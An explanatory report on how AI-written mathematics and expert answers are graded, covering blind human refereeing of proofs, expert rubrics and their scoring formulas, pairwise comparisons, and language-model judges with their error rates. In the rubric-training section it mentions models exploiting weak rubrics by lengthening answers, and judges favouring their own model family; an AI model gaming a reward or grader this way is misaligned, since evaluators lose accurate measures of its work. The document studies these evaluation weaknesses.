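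Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the solutions, again without knowing which system wrote each one. The table combines their correctness results with the list of underlying models in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Underlying models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
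| GPT-6 Astra | No harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. All of its solutions contained major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Together, the five systems solved all ten problems.

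The separate scores show that a correct solution can still be hard to read. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, yet the average exposition score was negative for a third of its solutions. Under the June scale, most readers would have seen only that the solutions passed. The exposition score matters to mathematicians who have to build on a proof, though anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore it.

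### When a proof is too long or too strange to check

Separating the scores only works if the referee can follow the proof well enough to judge it. According to Moskowitz, some of the AI-generated solutions in First Proof's first batch, which had no formal grading, were nearly impossible to vet. For the June round, the organisers limited each solution to 12 pages and sent the more intricate ones to three referees, but mathematicians still needed hours to decipher some correct but clumsy solutions.

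First Proof's referees couldn't send questions to the author, as journal referees can, because the AI systems had one attempt and no further contact. The referees had to work out unclear passages themselves or give up, and they were often generous. The UCLA harness used the word "admissible" throughout its solution to Problem 7 without defining it. The referees guessed that it meant a condition from the problem statement, and with that reading the proof was correct. In the harness's solution to Problem 2, one referee couldn't see why a step held until further analysis showed that it followed from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

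The referees were less generous on Problem 10, about operator algebras. One referee thought ProofCouncil's approach was correct but said that only a limited number of experts could understand the write-up, and that one of them would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. The verdict was major revisions, which is a fail. This seems fair, since a proof is of little use if hardly anyone can follow it. But it means an unreadable proof can fail even if every idea in it is sound, so a false reject is more likely for a system that writes badly.

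The opposite error, accepting a flawed proof, is harder to detect. One referee called the UCLA harness's solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Two other referees also found it correct, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the same problem passed, so there is no particular reason to doubt the verdict. Still, the longer and more tangled a proof is, the more a referee's approval rests on an impression that the steps look right, and AI systems can produce such proofs much faster than people can read them.

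### What expert grading costs

Thirty people spent two days grading 39 solutions, which comes to 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. Each solution had two or three readers, so a single report took between half a day and three-quarters of a day on average. Howlett notes that a journal takes half a year or more to review a typical proof, though much of that is surely waiting. The organisers sped up the process by bringing everyone together, which meant finding 30 specialists who were free on the same two days. Lauren Williams told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

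First Proof gave each referee a modest amount of research funding and paid its editors and directors nothing. If we value a specialist's day at $500, the June grading would have cost about $30,000, not counting travel and the meeting. Running all four systems cost about $9,100. At that rate, checking the answers costs roughly three times as much as producing them, and the ratio will probably grow as models become cheaper.

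First Proof raised some of its money by asking for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave, without conditions, and foundations paid for testing the academic teams' systems. Blind grading and published reports offer some protection against favouritism, because referees don't know whose solution they are grading and outsiders can check a suspicious verdict. They offer less protection against subtler influence, such as choosing problems or rules that happen to suit a donor.

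### Are the verdicts too subjective, and can anyone repeat them?

Unlike a program's score, a referee's verdict depends on who the referee is. This seems to be a minor problem when judging whether a proof is correct. The June referees nearly always agreed where their recommendations are clear, and most of the errors they found were ones another specialist could confirm, such as a counterexample or a missing theorem. The problem is greater for partial answers and exposition. Three other referees could reasonably have failed ProofCouncil on Problem 3, and that one verdict determined whether it came first outright. On exposition, the referees of Problem 7 had different favourites.

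The organisers don't claim to have removed judgment. Williams told Howlett that they had tried to be "as objective and transparent as possible" and had done "a pretty good job". They publish the problems, the solutions and the referees' reasons, so anyone who doubts a verdict can read them and argue about the mathematics. That is a better safeguard than most private tests offer, although few people have the knowledge to use it.

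A more serious difficulty is that an expert's verdict applies only to one solution. If a developer releases a new model after the referees have finished, their reports can't be used to grade its proofs. The UCLA team faced this problem when it tried Ansatz, a later harness, on the October problems after First Proof had finished. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Ansatz solved nine of the ten, the same number as ProofCouncil. But a language model did the grading by comparing Ansatz's recorded statements with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. The team had also let the harness continue past its original time limit on two problems. The two scores therefore don't measure the same thing.

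First Proof responds by holding new rounds, with the next planned for the first half of January 2027. The rounds give mathematicians a fresh and trustworthy comparison every few months, but they can't keep up with every AI release. Abouzaid described "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings of the June round.

The volume of AI-written mathematics has since grown well beyond what such meetings can handle. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a fully computer-checked proof, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. At First Proof's pace of a day and a half per solution, 30 specialists would need about 11 full working days to referee the roughly 216 results without a fully computer-checked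 proof. They would probably need longer, because nobody had finished human solutions to compare with the AI's.

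## Writing rubrics for answers that are not proofs

Benchmark makers in medicine, law, finance and the sciences often have experts write a rubric for each question in advance, and a judge model then checks every answer against it. First Proof instead calls in referees for every new batch of answers. Rubrics make grading a new model quick and cheap, but the experts have to predict what a good answer will look like.

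### From a task to a list of criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how rubrics were written for Scale AI's set of 1,100 questions in finance and law. A professional writes a question that they or their clients might really ask, then writes 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion has to test one thing, be plainly true or false of any answer, and include all the information a grader needs. "Shows sound legal judgment" would fail because two lawyers could read the same answer and disagree. "States that the tenant has 30 days to respond" would pass because even a grader who doesn't know the law can check it.

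The professional then places each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and picks a weight from that level's range. Criteria with negative weights take points off, for example when an answer discusses Section 355 of the US tax code and that section is irrelevant to the question. A second expert reviews and edits the rubric, and software checks that it follows the rules. Experts who hadn't written the tasks then judged whether each criterion was accurate and relevant, and approved 93.9% of the criteria.

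An invented medical example shows what comes out. A parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A paediatrician might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby the same day | 10 |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | 7 |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding normally | 5 |
| Asks how the parent took the temperature | 3 |
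| Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −8 |

### From criteria to a score

The usual formula comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, and PRBench uses it too:

score = (points earned − penalties) / (all positive points available)

Suppose a model tells the parent to have the baby seen that day and asks both questions, but gives no warning signs and recommends ibuprofen. It earns 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 points and loses 8. The positive criteria total 25 points, so the score is 10/25, or 40%.

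A very bad answer can score below zero. If a model only asks how the parent took the temperature and then recommends ibuprofen, it scores (3 − 8)/25, or −20%. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all the questions before setting a negative result to zero, so a model that scores 40% and −20% on two questions averages 10%. If they set each negative score to zero first, the average would be 20%, and a harmful answer would score the same as a blank one.

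The score also depends on how the experts word a fault. If the paediatrician replaced the penalty with an 8-point positive criterion, "does not recommend ibuprofen", the same answer would earn 18 of 33 points, or 55%. Akyürek and colleagues propose a second formula that measures from the lowest possible score instead of from zero, which gives 55% under either wording. They use it to compare categories of criteria but keep the usual formula for their main results.

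### The main benchmarks

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations with about ten criteria for each. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that compares itself with HealthBench. The leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but they remained unreliable. Scores fell by a third when researchers used the worst of 16 attempts at each question instead of the average.

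*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each question and its criteria, then revised them with a second person, and a third made the final adjustments. These people were generalists with strong science backgrounds who chose topics they knew, though the paper calls them experts.

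Working scientists wrote the research questions in OpenAI's FrontierScience, drawing on their own fields, and each question should take at least three to five hours. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *FrontierScience* that at least two other experts reviewed every question. Each rubric adds up to 10 points, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least 7. Some criteria allow half points. For example, in a question about phthalocyanine dyes, an answer earns a full point for explaining that the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over the nitrogen atoms that link the ring together, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that detail.

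Models did some or all of the rubric writing for two tests. For ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafted each rubric and experts rewrote it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write all the criteria for *DRBench Pro* from links between Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Questions | Criteria | Who wrote the criteria | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 600 in finance, 500 in law | 19,356 | 182 professionals | 51% finance, 50% law |
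| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | Science generalists | 68% |
| FrontierScience, research | 60 public | 10 points per question | 45 scientists | 25% |
| XpertBench | 1,346, of which 245 scored | About 17 per question | A model, then experts | 66% |
| DRBench Pro | 144 | 44,102 | A model | 57% |

These scores aren't comparable. A model that earned 6 of 10 points on every question would score 60% under PRBench's formula and zero on FrontierScience, which counts only answers that earn at least 7 points. FrontierScience also discarded or changed questions on which OpenAI's own models did well, and says the test is therefore likely to be biased against those models. It didn't measure how well human scientists do on the test.

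### How far graders agree

To choose a judge for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 questions. The experts agreed with each other with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Their average agreement was 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.54 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheap. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *FinResearchBench II*, where three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, agreed with one another at 0.62 and with three judge models at 0.69.

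A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. If two analysts each make independent mistakes on 10% of their yes/no verdicts, they will agree with each other 82% of the time, while a grader who makes no mistakes will agree with each of them 90% of the time. Analysts are prone to slips when they go through long lists of criteria, and models may make fewer. But a kappa of about 0.6 also means that many criteria were less clear-cut than the rules required.

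Sharma and colleagues tested whether graders should be able to call a criterion "partially satisfied", which earns half credit. They measured agreement between people and judge models with macro-F1. For each possible verdict, it combines the share of the judge's verdicts that people confirm with the share of people's verdicts that the judge reproduces, then averages the results across verdicts. Macro-F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with only yes or no. Huang and colleagues also found higher agreement with yes-or-no verdicts for all three of their judges. The score of their best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

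Some of that improvement comes from how the verdicts were grouped. In both studies, the judges gave three-level verdicts, and the researchers then merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". This removes every disagreement between those two verdicts and can't create a new one. Neither study shows that judges are more accurate when asked a yes/no question. Yes/no questions are still a good practical choice, because half credit made little difference to the results. It raised the scores of all three agents that Sharma and colleagues tested by six to eight points and left their order unchanged.

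The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to four points, while having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points.

### Criteria written by models

Expert time is the main expense of a rubric, so several groups have tried to write rubrics without experts. So far, expert-written criteria have worked better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which judges became about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones. It also cites evidence that scores are too high when the same model writes and applies the criteria.

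Luan and colleagues had models draft 14,450 criteria for financial reports and kept a criterion only if three judge models gave identical verdicts on all ten reports for that question. Only 26% survived, but the test is extremely strict. In a separate sample, the three judges agreed unanimously on 85% of individual verdicts, and a criterion with an 85% chance of unanimous agreement on each of ten reports would pass only about 20% of the time. A more important result is that over a quarter of the surviving criteria were ones that every report met, so they can't help separate good reports from bad.

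The model used to write the criteria may also affect which system scores highest. Claude Opus 5 led DRBench Pro, whose criteria came from another Claude model. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten of the questions with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company, Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 on those questions shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Opus 5 still came first, and ten questions are too few to say how much of the change was due to chance.

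### Good answers that nobody foresaw

One published PRBench rubric concerns how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without having to sell assets in a hurry. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to state four specific steps: adjusting the timing of payments, borrowing against collateral the same day, swapping collateral for better collateral, and rotating or selling part of the portfolio. An answer that gives only three of these earns none of the points, although PRBench's own rules say that a criterion should test one thing. An answer with a sound plan that works differently would also earn none.

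This objection holds despite the 93.9% approval rate, because the reviewers judged the criteria on the list and weren't looking for missing ones. It applies even more strongly to DRBench Pro. The agent receives a general request for a report, and the judge then checks the report for about 306 specific relationships between Wikipedia topics, a list the agent never sees. A thoughtful author could deliberately leave out most of these relationships.

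Rubric writers can reduce the problem by accepting alternatives. Another criterion in the bank example gives full credit for any two of six payment tactics. It is also reasonable to argue that a missing criterion need not change the ranking, since all the models are graded against the same list, as long as they all give fairly conventional answers. This argument gets weaker as models improve, because a strong system is more likely to find an approach the expert hadn't considered, as ProofCouncil did on First Proof's heat-flow problem.

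### Length and coverage

A single sentence telling the parent to take the baby to a doctor that day would score 10/25, or 40%, the same as the longer answer that recommended an unsuitable drug. Every positive criterion encourages longer answers, and a short answer that gets the main point right can't score well unless the rubric gives that point most of the weight.

Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three agents, so length accounts for only 6–8% of the variation in scores. They argue that longer reports score higher mainly because they contain more relevant information, but concede that judges might favour length even when scoring a single criterion. Longer answers don't always score higher. On DRBench Pro, Perplexity's research agent wrote about 9,000 words per report and scored 46%, while Grok 4.5 wrote about 1,700 and scored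 51%. On PRBench's finance questions, Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with much shorter answers.

Huang and colleagues also reran seven models on 24 questions with a target of 1,200 words per report. Qwen3.8 Max, which had averaged about 2,250 words, saw its score fall from 49% to 43%. Gemma 4, which had averaged about 640, wrote longer reports and rose from 32% to 34%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 17 points to 11. Length seems to explain a fair part of the original differences, though several models missed the target, and a model that has to shorten its report also loses real content.

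The effect is larger when developers train a model to raise its rubric score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, rewarding it partly for the share of criteria each plan met. The plans became much longer in early runs, so they limited plan length and penalised any overrun, but let the model reason at any length beforehand. Test makers can also correct for length after grading. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench with 525 questions from clinicians.

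### Points without sound reasoning

An answer can also earn points despite getting something essential wrong, because the formula lets good parts make up for bad ones. The XpertBench paper describes models that make a basic conceptual mistake early on, which makes the rest of the work unusable. Its formula adds up the weights of the criteria met and has no penalties, so such an answer can still earn points for later steps. In a FrontierScience question about waves in a plasma, the condition for the waves to become unstable is worth 1.5 points. An answer that gets only this condition wrong scores 8.5 and passes.

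Some test makers have made scoring stricter. Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory criteria from optional ones, because an answer that scores 60% could have a dangerous gap or just lack polish. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria, with physicians setting the threshold. PhysicianBench, a test of work with electronic health records that *InclusionMed* also uses, counts a case as solved only if every checkpoint passes. But strict scoring makes grading errors add up. If graders wrongly reject 5% of the checkpoints that an answer meets, a flawless answer to a case with seven checkpoints will fail about 30% of the time.

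A rubric can also test the reasoning itself. FrontierScience gives points for intermediate equations. Goel and colleagues told their judge to count a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general rules, such as having no overlooked flaws. They then asked machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training, and the experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. This is the best evidence that rubric scores capture something experts value, because training rewards a model for exploiting a bad rubric, and if the model had only learned to do that, the experts should have seen no improvement. However, the experts judged only the written plans, and nobody ran the experiments.

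### Whether the total tracks quality

Graders can agree on every criterion and still produce a total that doesn't reflect how good the answer is. To test for this, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate the overall quality of 72 reports from six agents on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared these ratings with the rubric scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

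The researchers' judge agreed closely with people on single criteria, with a macro-F1 of 0.89, but the share of criteria met correlated at only 0.60 with the experts' ratings. One reason is that 80% of the criteria concern topics three links away from the main subject, so this share mostly measures minor detail. The correlation rose to 0.83 with the same verdicts when the researchers gave each main branch of the topic a fair share of the score and rewarded reports that followed a line of inquiry in depth.

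Defenders of rubrics can fairly say that the fault lies in how the scores are added up, and that better weights can fix it. The expert weights in PRBench may already do so, but the kappa that Akyürek and colleagues measured can't show whether they do, because it concerns single criteria. The improvement in DRBench Pro also needs confirmation, because the researchers designed the better formula themselves and each correlation rests on only six reports per question.

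### Choosing between two finished pieces of work

Experts can judge which of two answers is better instead of checking each against a list of criteria and adding up a score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for professional tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced person seven hours on average, and the results include spreadsheets, slides and design files. Experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the finished work without knowing who had produced it. They judged work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, to be as good as or better than a human professional's 47.6% of the time.

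This method can reward a good idea that nobody foresaw, and a longer answer gains nothing unless the expert finds the extra length useful. However, it takes a lot of expert time. Each comparison took over an hour, and the researchers collected nine comparisons per model for each of the 220 published tasks. That comes to about 2,000 hours of expert time for every new model.

Experts also disagree more about which piece of work is better than about whether an answer meets a criterion. Two experts gave the same verdict on a comparison 71% of the time. If chance agreement is about half, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.42, against about 0.6 for the finance and law criteria. Part of the reason may be that experts also weighed layout and style. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points after the researchers told it to check its files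 for errors and formatting problems. Judging appearance would be a flaw in a test of knowledge, but it is reasonable for client work, where an unreadable spreadsheet is less useful. Style can also reveal which model produced the work, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They still recommend human graders, but others have since relied on models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its judge after the model agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample too small to show whether it is better or worse than the original. *WorkFactory* (2026) uses GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark in which a judge model picks the better of two anonymous submissions and the results are converted to Elo ratings, as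 in chess. Two of its models are rated 1612 and 1375, which on the usual Elo scale means that the judge should prefer the stronger one's work about 80% of the time. Human experts may prefer it more or less often, because the ratings are based only on the judge's choices.

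## Grading written proofs with a language model

If specialists are paid $500 a day, refereeing one First Proof solution costs about $750. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) reports that grading an olympiad proof cost 16 cents with Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a fifth of a cent with an open-weight model. Olympiad proofs are much shorter than research proofs, but the difference in cost is so large that most groups who test models on proofs now use a judge model for at least part of the grading.

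### Why a proof is hard to grade by machine

With a rubric for a medical or legal answer, a grader can check each criterion separately and add up the scores. A proof is harder to grade this way because one false step can invalidate everything after it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to prove that if four positive numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *t* satisfy 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) ≥ *xyzt*, then the sum of their squares is also at least *xyzt*. A model correctly stated that the sum of the numbers is at least four times the fourth root of their product. It then wrongly replaced the sum with this lower bound and concluded that eight times the fourth root of *xyzt* is at least *xyzt*.

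That step isn't valid, because replacing the larger side of an inequality with something smaller can make the inequality false. If *x* is 100 and the other numbers are 1, the given condition becomes 206 ≥ 100, which is true, but the model's conclusion becomes 25.3 ≥ 100. The expert gave the proof 0 out of 7, but the judge model, ProofAutoGrader, approved the step.

A correct proof may also look nothing like the reference solution. On a geometry problem, another model found a new approach that depended on a "key lemma", but left out a condition that the lemma needs. With that condition added, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works, so the expert gave the proof 6 points. ProofAutoGrader detected that the lemma was false as written and gave the proof 0.

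Gaps in a proof are harder to notice than false statements, because nothing on the page is wrong. OpenAI's o3 was asked to find every strictly increasing function *g* that takes all real values and satisfies *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. It tried functions of the form *ax* + *b*, found that *g*(*x*) = 5*x* works, and declared it the only solution. That answer is correct, but o3 had ruled out only other functions of that form. First Proof's referees repeatedly found the same kind of gap in research-level proofs, where the phrase "standard arguments" replaced the hardest step.

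### A grading pipeline, step by step

The judge model usually receives the problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and the candidate proof. A marking scheme is a rubric that assigns points to steps of the proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In the problem, a polynomial *P* of degree *n* has distinct, nonzero roots, and every divisor of *P* of a certain lower degree *k* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that *P* has a non-real root.

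| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get *n* divisors, and show that two of them have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that the polynomial without either root has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have real roots that are all different | 2 |

The scheme also limits a proof with a flawed last step to 5 points, and one that stops after the second step to 3. Testing particular examples or merely naming a theorem earns nothing.

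Luong and colleagues instruct their judge, ProofAutoGrader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to verify every step and to watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct. It must then give 7 points (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0. Their guidelines for each problem override these general rules.

The last stage combines several verdicts. Researchers can run one judge several times, which evens out its random variation, or use different models, which may also make different mistakes. They then take the median score, or require either a majority or all of the verdicts to be passes.

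### What the marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues tested which of these ingredients matter. Their dataset, ProofBench (not Luong and colleagues' IMO-ProofBench), contains 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five people with strong olympiad or similar backgrounds scored the proofs from 0 to 7. When two of them marked the same proof, their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. The table shows how far, on average, each judge's scores were from the experts', depending on what the judge received besides the problem and the proof.

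| Judge | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helps every judge far more than the reference solution does. Without either, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. This makes sense, because a judge can't assess whether a page of correct algebra makes progress on the hard part of a problem without first identifying that part.

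Some of the improvement comes from the judge and the experts using the same marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted the schemes, and the experts used them when grading. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problem, its scores differed more from the experts'. The original scheme probably influenced the experts' grades as well as helping the judge find errors.

Running the judge several times helped less. The median of five o3 runs differed from the experts' score by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run, and was within one point of it 78% of the time. Ma and colleagues read proofs that this combined judge, ProofGrader, had misgraded. They found that it gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even if the central claims were false. It also took off too many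 points for early slips in otherwise correct proofs, and sometimes counted the same flaw twice.

### How averages can agree when verdicts don't

Developers often quote much more impressive figures than these for judge models. IMO-ProofBench has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems, and Luong and colleagues had experts grade 14 models' proofs of all 60. They compared each model's average grade from the experts with its average from ProofAutoGrader. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would mean the two sets of averages lie exactly on a rising straight line. Across 170 internal systems that Google built while working toward its 2025 olympiad result, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

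A judge's average scores for models can have a 0.93 correlation with the true averages even if the judge is badly wrong about single proofs. If its errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points out of 7, averaging over 30 problems reduces that to 2.5/√30, or 0.46 points, which is 6.5% of the maximum. The 14 models' true averages on the advanced problems ranged from 3% to 66%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so the expected correlation is 17/√(17² + 6.5²), or 0.93.

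The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Without the strongest one, the standard deviation of the true averages would be about 10 points, and the same judge's correlation would be only 0.84. The correlation may have been lower for the internal systems because they were closer together in ability. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant bias, so a judge that gave every model ten points too many could still have a correlation of 1.

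Luong and colleagues tested how accurately models grade individual proofs with IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with expert grades. The models had to sort the proofs into four roughly equal groups, from incorrect to correct. The best, o3, put 54% in the right group, compared with about 25% for guessing. Unlike ProofAutoGrader, these models had no reference solution or marking scheme, so the figure understates what ProofAutoGrader can do. ProofAutoGrader is good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but its grades for individual proofs need checking. Luong and colleagues recommend that people do this, and they used experts for all their main results on IMO-ProofBench.

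### Leniency by judge and by field

Judges also differ in how lenient they are. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected proofs by five models for 272 university-level problems in ten fields. Forty-eight people with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them, and then seven judge models graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 90.2%, including three-quarters of those the experts had failed.

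DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', partly by luck, because its two kinds of error mostly cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. These false accepts and false rejects made up about 13% and 8% of all proofs, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

The same judge can be generous in one field and harsh in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges mark complex analysis proofs down for omitting routine steps that experts accept without seeing them written out. The difference may also have a simpler cause, which is how many of the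 proofs in each field are wrong. Models often fail at combinatorics, so a judge has many wrong proofs to overrate, while in a field where most proofs are right, nearly all of its mistakes will be scores that are too low. Either way, such judges obscure which fields models are weakest in. According to the experts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the differential equations problems but only 27% of the combinatorics problems, and a lenient judge would make that gap look smaller.

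A judge may favour proofs from its own model family. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.4 points but did not overrate o3's. However, o3 and DeepSeek R1 also scored Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's, so part of the explanation must be that Gemini's proofs looked better than they were. Gonzalez and colleagues allowed for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, and found that judges favoured their own family by at most 0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is too small to matter next to the differences in leniency. Two of the seven judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

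Changing the rubric did little to fix the errors. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro two rubrics for each problem, one that allowed whatever an expert would take for granted and another that penalised advanced theorems a student hadn't derived. Its grades had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second. This is compatible with the large effect of marking schemes in ProofBench, because both rubrics already specified what a solution to that particular problem needed.

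### Majority or unanimity

Grayzel asked whether several cheap judges could replace an expensive one. The cheap judges were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B, all open-weight models. Each received the reference solution but no marking scheme, and a proof passed with a score of 6 or 7. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86%, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The sample is too small to rank the top four, but the two best cheap judges were about as accurate as the expensive ones. That may hold only when the judge has a reference solution, because a judge without one has to do more of the mathematics itself.

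The three cheap judges then graded all 1,000 proofs, of which the experts had passed 341 and failed 659. Grayzel's published rates correspond to the following counts.

| Judge or rule | Good proofs rejected | Bad proofs accepted | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16 | 183 | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 120 | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64 | 63 | 34.0% |
| Majority of the three | 30 | 107 | 41.8% |
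| All three must pass it | 76 | 45 | 31.0% |

Grayzel had expected the majority vote to be the safest choice, but it was no more accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. Compared with the majority vote, requiring unanimity let through fewer than half as many bad proofs but rejected more than twice as many good ones. Which rule is better depends on which mistake does more harm, so someone who wants to announce a result should require unanimity, and someone looking for promising ideas should not.

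Even when the judges unanimously passed a proof, they were wrong about one time in seven. However, the experts had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 proofs that were wrongly passed. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to mark such proofs as either a clear fail or a pass.

Grayzel also ran the judges on ProofBench, and their order reversed. Gemma-4-31B, the least accurate on IMO-GradingBench, had the highest Cohen's kappa of the three, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest. A team therefore has little reason to expect the judge that did best on someone else's proofs to do best on the team's own. The trade-off between majority and unanimity also appeared on ProofBench.

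### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Evaluators can correct a judge's score if they know its error rates. For example, a hypothetical system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong proofs | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| **Total** | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

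The judge's grades give a score of 31% when the true score is 20%, and only 190 of the 310 accepted proofs (61%) are correct. This happens even though the judge is fairly accurate, because wrong proofs are four times as common as correct ones. If only 2% of the proofs were correct, as might happen with very hard problems, the grades would give a score of about 17%, and only 11% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

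Let *s* be the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, *f* the share of wrong proofs that it accepts, and *p* the true score. The reported score is *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

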